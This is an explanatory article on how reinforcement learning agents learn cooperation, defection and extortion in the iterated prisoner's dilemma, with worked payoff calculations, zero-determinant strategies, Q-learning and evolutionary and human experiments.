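# Learned extortion and cooperation among reinforcement learning agents in repeated games

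## What game do the agents play, and how do they learn?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning rule adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward in future. When two agents learn together, each one's reward depends on what the other does, and the other's behaviour keeps changing. Researchers study this mostly in small repeated games, especially the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose to cooperate or defect in each round. A player gets more reward in any one round by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Agents that each pursue only their own reward in this game sometimes end up in mutual defection and sometimes in stable cooperation. They can also end up in extortion, where one agent rewards the other just enough to keep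 it cooperating on unfair terms.

The prisoner's dilemma is much older than the learning methods. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). They wanted to know whether real players would reach the outcome that theory predicts. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners under interrogation.

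### The payoffs of a single round

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), both from a Google research team, use the same payoffs. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff, and the second is the payoff of its co-player, the other agent in the game.

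| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In all four cells, an agent receives 2 if its co-player cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates itself. Mutual cooperation therefore gives 2 − 1 = 1, and cooperating alone gives 0 − 1 = −1. Biologists call this a donation game. In the general version in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, a cooperator incurs a cost *c* to give the other player a benefit *b*; here *b* is 2 and *c* is 1. Not every prisoner's dilemma can be split into two separate effects like this. Because the players choose simultaneously, an agent's choice can't affect whether it receives the 2 in the current round, so cooperating always earns it exactly 1 less in that round than defecting would.

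Some papers use different payoffs for the same game. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, subtract 2 from every payoff, which makes them all zero or negative but doesn't change how any two strategies compare.

In game theory, a player's best response is the strategy that earns them the most against a given strategy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Defecting saves a player 1 whatever the other does, so it is always the best response, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. Both players then get 0, although they would each get 1 if both cooperated.

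### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, a move can affect what the co-player does later, and strategies can use this. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but after a single defection it defects for good.

Whether such threats work depends on how much future rewards count. This is usually represented by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward in the next round counts γ times as much as the same reward now, one in the round after that γ² times as much, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes little mathematical difference whether γ is a discount or the probability that the game continues for another round. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, which, read as a probability, means the game lasts 25 rounds on average.

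Suppose an agent's co-player plays tit for tat. Defecting once earns the agent 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. If the agent then returns to cooperating, the co-player retaliates in the next round and the agent gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2 that is discounted to 2γ. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting once when 2γ ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 1/2. Against grim trigger, the agent loses 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), which gives the same threshold. At γ = 0.96, cooperating is clearly better against either strategy.

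So two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, and so are two grim-trigger players. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, for any γ, because cooperating with a permanent defector only lowers a player's own payoff. By the folk theorem, for any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other that fraction of the time. Equilibrium analysis therefore shows that cooperation can last once established, but it is not enough to predict how two learning agents will end up playing, because that depends on the learning process.

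When two tit-for-tat players meet, a single accidental defection lowers both their average payoffs. Each player copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting, and each one's payoff alternates between 2 and −1. That averages 0.5 per round, whereas forgiving the accident would have returned both players to 1 per round.

If a game has a known length, rational players defect in the last round because their choice can't affect later play. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Weis and colleagues nonetheless train on games of exactly 100 rounds, which they judge long enough for their small neural networks to behave as if the game had no end. That judgement rests on what such networks learn in practice, since an agent that kept an exact count would still have a reason to defect in round 100.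 People also play long games of known length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds.

### Five probabilities and an exact score

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its moves. The simplest useful kind here is the memory-one policy, which looks only at the previous round. Five cooperation probabilities describe it completely: one for the opening move, and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the round before. With C for cooperate, D for defect and the agent's own move written first, some familiar strategies look like this, in a notation that *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* also uses:

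| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after a payoff of 2 or 1 and switches after 0 or −1. Learned policies usually have values between 0 and 1.

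When both players use memory-one policies, nobody needs to simulate the game to know how well they do. Meulemans and colleagues give the agent's expected return, its total discounted reward, as

**J = r (I − γM)⁻¹ s₀**

Here *s₀* is a column of the probabilities that the first round ends in CC, CD, DC or DD. *M* is a four-by-four matrix in which each column gives the probabilities of the next round's four outcomes after one particular outcome in the current round. The row *r* = (1, −1, 2, 0) lists the agent's payoff for each outcome, and *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying *s₀* by *M* once gives the outcome probabilities for the second round, multiplying by *M* again gives those for the third, and so on. The return is the sum of the expected payoffs from all rounds, each weighted by its power of γ. The inverse matrix in the formula is the closed form of that infinite sum, just as 1/(1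 − γ) is the closed form of 1 + γ + γ² + ….

A pairing of tit for tat with permanent defection is small enough to work by hand. Tit for tat opens with cooperation and the defector does not, so the first round is certainly CD from the side of tit for tat, and *s₀* = (0, 1, 0, 0). The transitions are certain too:

| Next outcome | From CC | From CD | From DC | From DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
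| CD | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The game starts in CD, then moves to DD and stays there. The discounted number of rounds in each outcome, (I − γM)⁻¹ s₀, is therefore (0, 1, 0, γ/(1 − γ)). Multiplying by the payoffs gives tit for tat a total of −1. The defector's payoffs for the same four outcomes are (1, 2, −1, 0), so its total is 2. Neither total depends on γ, because both players' payoffs are 0 in every round after the first.

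Two tit-for-tat players earn 1/(1 − γ) each, or 25 at γ = 0.96, while two permanent defectors earn 0. An agent choosing between these two strategies would do better with tit for tat if its chance of meeting another tit-for-tat player were above 1 in 24. Learning agents instead start somewhere between the two strategies and change their probabilities of cooperating in small steps, and those that ignore each other's learning mostly end up defecting.

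### How a policy improves

Policy gradient methods change a policy's parameters in small steps, in the direction that raises its expected reward. For memory-one policies, a computer can calculate this direction exactly by differentiating the formula above for J with respect to each of the five parameters.

The slope combines the effect of the agent's move on its payoff in the current round with its effect on the co-player's later moves. If the agent cooperates with probability *p* and its co-player with probability *q*, the expected payoff from a single round is 2*q* − *p*, which falls by 1 as *p* rises from 0 to 1, whatever *q* is. Against tit for tat, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and adds 2γ a round later, so the overall slope points towards cooperation. Against a permanent defector, cooperating doesn't change the co-player's later moves, so only the immediate loss remains.

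The ordinary gradient does not account for the change in the co-player's parameters when the co-player next updates. An agent that uses this gradient, and so updates as if its co-player were not learning, is a naive learner. A learning-aware agent accounts for how its behaviour affects the co-player's learning when it trains.

Most games have no formula like J, and agents have to estimate the slope from experience. The agent first plays a batch of episodes, an episode being one complete repeated game, without changing its policy. For every move it made, the algorithm then adds up the discounted reward that followed and compares the sum with a baseline, the reward it would have expected at that point. Moves that did better than the baseline become more probable and moves that did worse become less so. In symbols,

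**∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ | xₜ) · (Rₜ − b(xₜ)) ]**

where π(aₜ | xₜ) is the probability of the move actually made in round *t* given what the agent had observed, Rₜ is the discounted reward from that round on, *b* is the baseline and E is the average over episodes. The baseline does not alter the average direction of the update. It removes noise, which matters because the reward after any one move also reflects dozens of other moves by both players.

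Actor-critic methods learn the baseline. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second output that estimates the value V(x), the return to expect from the current situation onwards. In advantage actor-critic, or A2C, the quantity that drives the update is the advantage, which in its simplest form is

**A = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)**

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 10 from the current situation. The agent defects, receives a payoff of 2, and moves to a situation where the critic predicts a return of 5. With γ = 0.96, the advantage is 2 + 4.8 − 10 = −3.2, so the update makes that defection less likely even though it earned the highest payoff in the table. Weis and colleagues train the critic at the same time by reducing its squared prediction error, and add a term that keeps the policy somewhat random so that the agent keeps trying both moves.

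Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is related to A2C but makes several updates from each batch and limits how far they move the policy. The batch records how the old policy performed, so it becomes less reliable as evidence as the new policy moves away from the old one. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of each move's new probability to its old one, and once that ratio has shifted by more than a set margin in the favoured direction, shifting it further doesn't improve the objective. Meulemans and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 and go over each batch four times. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, the learning-aware agents train with PPO and the naive learners with A2C. Neither method includes a term for fairness or for the co-player's reward, so if agents trained this way cooperate, it is because cooperating increased their own reward.

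### Rounds, episodes and training

A memory-one policy, which sees only the last round, cannot adapt much during a game. After a round of mutual cooperation, tit for tat and an unconditional cooperator look the same. A single defection would tell them apart, since only tit for tat would defect in response, but a memory-one policy soon no longer has that information. This is a handicap when the agent does not know its co-player's policy, but not against a known memory-one policy, because the last round contains everything that co-player will react to.

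Programmers have long hand-coded strategies that identify their opponents. Adaptive Pavlov, for example, played tit for tat for six rounds, estimated from the opponent's moves which strategy it was facing, and switched to the best reply it had been programmed with. It won a tournament held about twenty years after Robert Axelrod's contests of the early 1980s.

A recurrent neural network can learn to do something similar. After each round, it combines the latest outcome with its hidden state, a list of numbers carried over from earlier rounds (128 of them in the networks of Weis and colleagues), and produces a new hidden state and a probability of cooperating. Its move in round 60 can therefore depend on everything since round 1. The network adapts to the history so far while its weights, the parameters that training adjusts, stay the same throughout the episode. This is called in-context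 learning.

Learning in these experiments therefore happens at two speeds, both slower than play itself:

| Timescale | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Round | The two moves and their payoffs | The policy's weights |
| Episode | The history, the hidden state and so the agent's behaviour | The policy's weights |
| Training | The weights, after each batch of episodes | The game and the learning rule |

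Evolutionary models divide time similarly. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, individuals play repeated games with fixed strategies on a short timescale and revise those strategies based on their payoffs on a long one.

Meulemans and colleagues group episodes into a series, which adds a level between the episode and training. Their naive learner plays 16 ten-round episodes in parallel, then updates its weights, and does this 20 times in a row. The learning-aware agent's network keeps its hidden state across the series, so the agent observes how the co-player's behaviour changes from one episode to the next. Its own weights change only after the series ends. An agent therefore needs many episodes to influence a co-player that adapts through its weights, but one episode can be enough if the co-player adapts in context.

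## What is extortion in a repeated game, and why does an adapting player give in?

A player extorts its co-player when it makes cooperation the co-player's best reply and still keeps the larger share of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of memory-one policies that can do this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, although game theorists had long assumed that no simple strategy could.

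With the payoffs used here, one of these policies cooperates with probability 5/7 after the co-player cooperated, and never after it defected. Suppose the co-player cooperates in a fraction *y* of all rounds. The extorter then cooperates in 5*y*/7 of them. Since cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, their average payoffs per round are

**co-player: 2 · 5y/7 − y = 3y/7**

**extorter: 2y − 5y/7 = 9y/7**

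The extorter earns three times as much as the co-player at every value of *y*. The co-player can't change that ratio, but it controls the total payoff and earns most by always cooperating. When it does, it gets 3/7, or about 0.43, while the extorter gets about 1.29, which is more than the 1 the extorter would get from mutual cooperation. If the co-player always defects, both get 0.

Cooperating lowers the co-player's payoff by 1 now and gives it a 5/7 chance of receiving 2 in the next round, worth 10/7 on average. If the co-player discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, cooperating is worthwhile when γ is above 0.7, compared with 0.5 against tit for tat.

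### How one player fixes the ratio alone

Press and Dyson proved their result by writing a player's long-run payoff, or any weighted sum of the two players' payoffs, as a ratio of two determinants. One column of each determinant depends only on the first player's four probabilities. If the first player chooses these probabilities so that this column equals the column of weighted payoffs in the numerator, the numerator is zero, and so is the weighted sum, whatever the co-player does. This is why such a strategy is called a zero-determinant strategy.

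*Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a more elementary proof that tracks only the first player's probability of cooperating. For the 5/7 policy, the table compares the extorter's last move (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting) with its probability of cooperating in the next round. Each outcome lists the extorter's move first.

| Outcome | Just did | Next probability | Change | Extorter's payoff minus 3 × co-player's |
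|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 5/7 | −2/7 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| CD | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 − 6 = −7 |
| DC | 0 | 5/7 | 5/7 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change is exactly one seventh of the last column. Over the whole game, the changes add up to the extorter's final probability of cooperating minus its initial one, which cannot be more than 1. The average change per round therefore approaches zero as the game gets longer, and so does the average of the last column. This means the extorter's average payoff approaches three times the co-player's.

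This argument holds whatever policy the co-player uses, so the co-player cannot escape the ratio by using a longer memory or changing strategy mid-game. It also follows that over *N* rounds, the extorter's expected average payoff differs from three times the co-player's by at most 7/*N*, which is 0.07 in a game of 100 rounds.

To force some other ratio χ, called the extortion factor, a player makes the change in each row proportional to its own payoff minus χ times the co-player's. With the payoffs used here, Press and Dyson's formulas become

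**after CC: 1 − φ(χ − 1)**

**after CD: 1 − φ(1 + 2χ)**

**after DC: φ(χ + 2)**

**after DD: 0**

The scale φ sets how strongly the policy reacts to the last round. It must be above 0, and it can be at most 1/(1 + 2χ) because a larger value would make the second probability negative. Setting χ = 3 and φ to its maximum, 1/7, gives the 5/7 policy. Halving φ to 1/14 gives the probabilities 6/7, 1/2, 5/14 and 0, which force the same ratio. Setting χ = 1 and φ to its maximum, 1/3, gives the probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0, which is tit for tat. It belongs to the same family as the extorters but forces equal payoffs.

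For any allowed φ, a co-player that cooperates at rate *y* earns 3*y*/(1 + 2χ), and the extorter earns 3χ*y*/(1 + 2χ). The next table is for a co-player that always cooperates, and its second column uses the largest allowed φ.

| χ | Chance of returning cooperation | Extorter's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.14 |
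| No limit | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 |

The extorter's payoff approaches 1.5 but never reaches it. At 1.5, the extorter would return cooperation exactly half the time, which would only offset the co-player's cost of 1 and leave the co-player no reason to cooperate. Discounting lowers this limit. At γ = 0.96, a co-player facing the policies in the table gains from cooperating only if χ is below 35.5.

Extortion is one use of this kind of control. A zero-determinant player can also fix its co-player's payoff at any level between 0 and 1. For example, if it cooperates with probability 3/4 after its co-player cooperates and 1/4 after its co-player defects, the co-player averages 0.5 whatever the co-player does. Press and Dyson show that no player can fix its own payoff in this way.

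### Who gives in, and to whom

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of co-player. An evolutionary player adjusts its policy to raise its own score, without considering that the other player might also change. A naive learner fits this description. A player with a "theory of mind" recognises that the extorter may change strategy in response to its behaviour.

An evolutionary player that starts out always defecting can at first improve only by becoming slightly more willing to cooperate after mutual defection. This raises its payoff at a rate of 3/(1 + 2χ), or 3/7 against the χ = 3 extorter. Changing its other three cooperation probabilities has no effect yet, because the outcomes they apply to never occur. Press and Dyson simulated such a player against an extorter with χ = 5, using the common payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting on a cooperator and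 0 for being defected on. They tried ten versions of the player, which differed in how easily each probability could change. In all ten, the extorter reached its maximum of 3.94 points per round, while the adapting player got 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens, but none of the many other runs they tried stopped short of that maximum.

This works only if the extorter keeps its policy fixed. Once the co-player cooperates unconditionally, the extorter could earn 2 per round instead of 9/7 by always defecting. If the extorter also followed its own gradient, it would move towards defection, and the co-player would then lose its incentive to cooperate.

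A co-player that expects the extorter to adapt may have good reason to refuse to cooperate fully. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing hurts the extorter more than the co-player. If the co-player of a χ = 3 extorter cooperates half the time instead of always, it loses about 0.21 per round and the extorter loses about 0.64. But if the extorter never changes its strategy, the co-player gets nothing in return for that loss.

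Two extorters do badly against each other. If both play the 5/7 policy, each one's chance of cooperating is 5/7 of the other's chance in the round before. Even if both open with cooperation, that chance falls to about 3.5% after ten rounds. Once both defect in the same round, neither ever cooperates again, and their long-run average is 0. Either could earn 3/7 by switching to unconditional cooperation, so the deadlock need not last if both are still learning.

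### Extortion in evolving populations

As a successful strategy spreads through a population, its players meet each other more often. This hurts extorters, because they earn nothing from each other. With χ = 3, a population of only extorters and unconditional cooperators settles at two extorters for every three cooperators. Both then earn about 0.77, less than if everyone cooperated, and a permanent defector who joined them would earn 1.2.

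Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations of different sizes playing a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Players could use five strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, tit for tat, extortion with χ = 2, and win-stay, lose-shift. Randomly paired players compared their average payoffs and tended to copy whoever was doing better, and players occasionally switched strategies at random. Extortion was never the most common strategy, but it helped cooperation get started. Among defectors, an extorter earns 0, the same as they do, so extorters can become common by chance. If the population is large enough, win-stay, lose-shift then earns more than extortion and takes over.

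In further simulations, new players could adopt any memory-one policy. Extortion became more common than chance would predict only in very small populations, where players meet few others of their own kind. In populations of more than 20, over 98% of players used something close to win-stay, lose-shift. The success of win-stay, lose-shift depends on the benefit being more than twice the cost. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, a permanent defector earns 1 per round against a win-stay, lose-shift player, the same as two win-stay, lose-shift players each earn against each other. The extorters' weakness against their own kind does not depend on that condition.

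Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that another kind of zero-determinant strategy, the generous kind, which forgives defections, dominates evolving populations. When two players earn less than they would from mutual cooperation, the generous player bears more of the loss. When two generous players meet, both earn the full payoff for mutual cooperation. Extorters could avoid hurting each other if they recognised other extorters, but Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, expect this advantage to be short-lived because other strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition.

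Extortion does much better between two separate populations than within one, because extorters then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled 40 hosts, each with 20 symbionts (organisms living in or on it), and let both sides evolve from unconditional cooperation. When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times faster, they first gained by defecting, but the hosts then evolved extortion and forced them to cooperate. The hosts ended up with more than ten times the symbionts' payoff. Biologists call this the Red King effect, where the side that adapts more slowly gets more because the faster side adjusts to it. Two learning agents resemble two populations more than one, since each faces only the other.

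### People sometimes refuse

In 2014, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology tested extortion on people, using computer programs with fixed strategies as the extorters (Phys.org, *Extortioners are only temporarily successful, game theory experiment demonstrates*, 2014). Chen and Fu report in *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) that the programs outscored their human co-players but greatly lowered their own scores, because people cooperated much less with the more extortionate programs.

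Extortion did better in a later experiment. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) also paired people with computer players. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew their co-player was a computer. Once people had learned how their co-player behaved, they cooperated with extortionate programs about as often as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs finished with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

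The two results are compatible if people refuse partly to change the other player's behaviour, since refusing then makes less sense against a program that cannot respond. A naive learner does not refuse for this reason. Refusing can fail even against people, if they have a strong reason to hold out. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) studied human extorters who received a bonus for competitiveness. In Chen and Fu's account of these experiments, co-players could give up trying to discipline the extorters, though their occasional defections still reduced the extorters' earnings.

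### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

Press and Dyson fixed the extorter's strategy and let the co-player adapt. Chen and Fu instead fixed the co-player's strategy and looked for ones against which an extorter would do best to become fair. They call a strategy unbending if the extorter's payoff against it does not depend on φ and falls steadily as the extorter raises χ.

One example is a forgiving version of tit for tat that always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates after one in five defections. Against it, the χ = 3 extorter cooperates in a third of all rounds and the forgiving player in 47% of them. The extorter earns 0.6 and the forgiving player 0.2, still a ratio of three to one, but the extorter would now earn more by demanding less. It would earn 0.67 with χ = 2, and close to 1 as χ approached 1. Raising χ to 10 would reduce its payoff to 0.53.

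While it resists, the forgiving player gets 0.2 per round, less than half of the 0.43 it would get by cooperating unconditionally. Resisting benefits it only if the extorter responds by lowering χ, so an agent that maximises its own reward against a fixed extorter has no reason to learn such a strategy.

Chen and Fu's abstract lists win-stay, lose-shift as an unbending strategy, but their analysis shows that this is true only in games where the two payoffs from one-sided cooperation add up to less than the two payoffs from mutual defection. Here the sums are 2 − 1 = 1 and 0, so win-stay, lose-shift is not unbending. In games that meet the condition, an extorter can even end up with less than its co-player.

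Unbending strategies can also influence learners that do not start as extorters. Chen and Fu had a player use gradient ascent to increase its own payoff in a donation game with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1. The player adjusted separate probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. Against the more generous zero-determinant strategies, it learned to return every act of cooperation, whatever its starting point. Against some other unbending strategies, the outcome depended on the starting point, and the player could end up always defecting.

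When both players adapt, how fast each adapts relative to the other matters, as it did for the hosts and symbionts. Chen and Fu describe an arms race in which a player that adapts quickly gains at first but may lose influence in the long run. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that adding an unbending strategy to a spatial population suppresses extortion no matter how large χ is, assuming that payoffs affect reproduction only weakly and mutations are rare.

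### Detecting extortion in observed play

Few strategies satisfy the extortion formulas exactly. A learned policy might come close, or extort some co-players and not others. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how close a player's observed behaviour is to extortion.

They count how often the player cooperated after each of the four outcomes, which gives four estimated probabilities even if the player uses a longer memory. Subtracting 1 from the first two gives the changes in the proof above. If mutual defection does not pay 0, they subtract its payoff from every payoff. They then choose weights α for the player's payoffs and β for the co-player's so that the weighted sums come as close as possible to the four changes. The sum of the squared errors is the distance from extortion,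 and −β/α is the estimate of χ. A player counts as extortionate if the distance is small and χ is above 1.

Both conditions are necessary. With the payoffs used here, a permanent defector fits perfectly, with a distance of 0, but its χ is −2. It gains 2 for every 1 its co-player loses, so it gives the co-player no reason to cooperate.

Short games give poor estimates. In an example of 20 rounds, a known extorter that cooperates half the time after CD did so only one time in five. Knight and colleagues used matches of 2,000 rounds, each repeated 60 times, and recovered the factors of known extorters almost exactly. Some outcomes may never occur, which is a harder problem. If an extorter's co-player always cooperates, nobody sees how the extorter would react to a defection. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the player's overall rate of cooperation. For the χ = 3 extorter, this would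 set the cooperation rate to 5/7 in all four cases, which gives an estimated χ of only 1.33 and a distance of 0.68. Extortion is thus hard to detect when it has fully succeeded, unless someone also tests the player against a co-player that sometimes defects.

Knight and colleagues applied the measure to a tournament of 204 strategies with the 3, 1, 5 and 0 payoffs. A strategy wins a match if it scores more than its co-player.

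| Strategy | Rank by score | Points per round | Matches won | Mutual defection | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% | 1.06 |
| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% | 0.77 |
| Extorter, χ = 2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% | 0.02 |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% | 0.06 |

The extorter won most of its matches but came fifth from last, because it spent about two thirds of its rounds in mutual defection. The top strategy bases each move on the co-player's first two moves and both players' last two. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) had produced it in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, using an evolutionary algorithm that selected for its own score against a large collection of strategies. Like other high scorers, it was usually far from extortionate but came close to extortion against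 weak co-players. It cooperated with strong strategies and exploited weak ones, although it was not explicitly trained to tell them apart.

Most of the strategies in this tournament followed preset rules and did not learn from their rewards. The extorters' low rank shows that few of these rules give in to extortion, but not how a learning agent would respond. Rankings also depend on which strategies take part and under what conditions. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

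## Where do agents end up if they ignore each other's learning?

Two naive learners, which ignore each other's learning, usually end up defecting on each other when they train with policy gradients. They often learn to cooperate when they instead train with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move.

### When cooperating pays

Suppose an agent's co-player cooperates with probability *a* after the agent has cooperated and with probability *b* after the agent has defected. Cooperating costs the agent 1 now and raises its chance of receiving 2 in the next round by *a* − *b*, so it pays only if 2γ(*a* − *b*) is greater than 1, or

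**γ(a − b) > 1/2**

This matches the earlier thresholds of 0.5 against tit for tat (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) and 0.7 against the χ = 3 extorter (*a* = 5/7, *b* = 0). If *a* equals *b*, cooperating is never the better choice, however often the co-player cooperates.

If *a* and *b* are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, the condition holds about one time in eight, because the pairs where *a* exceeds *b* by more than 1/2 form a triangle of area 1/8 in the unit square of possible pairs. At γ = 0.96, the chance is 11.5%. For cooperation to last, both agents need this incentive, and even with γ close to 1, only about one in 64 random pairs of agents starts with both having it.

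### How the drift feeds itself

When both agents use policies of this kind and follow their own gradients, each earns more by lowering both of its probabilities as long as γ(*a* − *b*) is below 1/2. The slope of an agent's reward with respect to *a* is proportional to the number of rounds that follow a cooperative move by the co-player, and the slope with respect to *b* is proportional to the number that follow a defection. As both agents defect more, fewer rounds follow cooperation, so *a* has less effect on their rewards.

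Two identical learners with γ close to 1 each cooperate in a fraction *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*) of rounds in the long run, so *a* and *b* fall at rates in the ratio *b* to 1 − *a*. This keeps (1 − *a*)² + *b*² constant. If both agents start by cooperating half the time regardless of what happened before, the sum is 1/2, and *a* has fallen to about 0.29 by the time *b* reaches 0.

The agents have become slightly reciprocal, with *a* − *b* growing from 0 to 0.29, but cooperating is only worthwhile when *a* − *b* exceeds 0.5. Both now always defect, so no round follows a cooperative move and *a* stops changing. A higher *a* would have given the co-player a reason to cooperate, which would have benefited the agent later. The naive gradient leaves out this benefit, and learning-aware methods try to include it.

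A further difficulty for agents that learn from sampled games is that they can have very little data on how their co-player responds to mutual cooperation. If each agent cooperates independently in 10% of rounds, both cooperate in only 1% of them. A batch of 16 ten-round games, the size that Meulemans and colleagues use for their naive learners, then contains an average of 1.6 rounds of mutual cooperation.

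The drift toward defection occurs even without sampling noise, so noise is not its main cause. Foerster and colleagues ran pairs of naive learners 50 times with exact gradients, starting from random policies, and the pairs mostly learned to defect. Their average reward was close to the payoff for mutual defection. Learners that estimated their gradients from sampled games got noisier but similar results.

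Some experiments make defection even more likely by giving agents too simple a policy. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) points out that many studies of failed cooperation let agents learn only one probability of cooperating. For such an agent, *a* always equals *b*, so it cannot reciprocate.

### How Q-learning can reach cooperation

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one number, Q, for every combination of situation and move. Each number estimates the total discounted reward from making that move and then playing as well as possible. If the situation is the outcome of the previous round, the table has eight numbers. After each round, the agent updates only the number for the move it just made:

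**Q(situation, move) ← (1 − α) · Q(situation, move) + α · [reward + γ · best Q in the next situation]**

The learning rate α sets how far Q moves towards the new estimate. The agent usually chooses the move with the higher Q, but with a small probability ε it explores by trying the other move.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that such agents can go from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. Their proof is for self-play, where both players use and update the same table. The simplest case has no exploration. With the payoffs used here and γ = 0.96, suitable starting values would be:

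| Previous round | Q for cooperating | Q for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 5 | 10 |
| Both cooperated | 15 | 20 |

Defecting has the higher value in both rows, so play starts with mutual defection. This pays 0, so the value of defecting after mutual defection falls from 10 towards 0. Once it is below 5, both players switch to cooperating after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they now alternate between the two outcomes. The value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 20 towards 12.2, which is the value of alternating when the last outcome was mutual cooperation. When it drops below 15, both players start cooperating after mutual cooperation too, and they keep cooperating from then on. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation then rises towards 25.

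Because the players share a table and never explore, they always make the same move, so neither ever receives the payoff of 2 for defecting against a cooperator or learns that it could. With the payoffs used here, a single defection against win-stay, lose-shift would be worthwhile. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns 2 and then 0, while cooperating twice earns 1 + γ, which is always less than 2.

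The theorem doesn't apply to games like this. It requires γ to be greater than the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Here that ratio is 1, and γ is always below 1. Where the condition holds, the agents must also start from mutual defection with "optimistic" values. Their initial value for cooperating after mutual defection must be higher than what permanent defection earns, and their initial value for cooperating after mutual cooperation must be between what alternating earns and what permanent cooperation earns.

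Bertrand and colleagues show that agents that do explore, but rarely, and have a small learning rate α very probably reach a cooperative policy within a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Cooperative here means either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating policy from the middle of the example, under which the players cooperate only half the time. In simulations with γ = 0.6 and a strong incentive to cooperate, no run reached cooperation at an exploration rate of ε = 0.2. A version with a neural network in place of the table also learned win-stay, lose-shift. The proof depends on self-play, but Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which agents with separate tables still cooperated most of the time.

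### Cooperation rates compared with people

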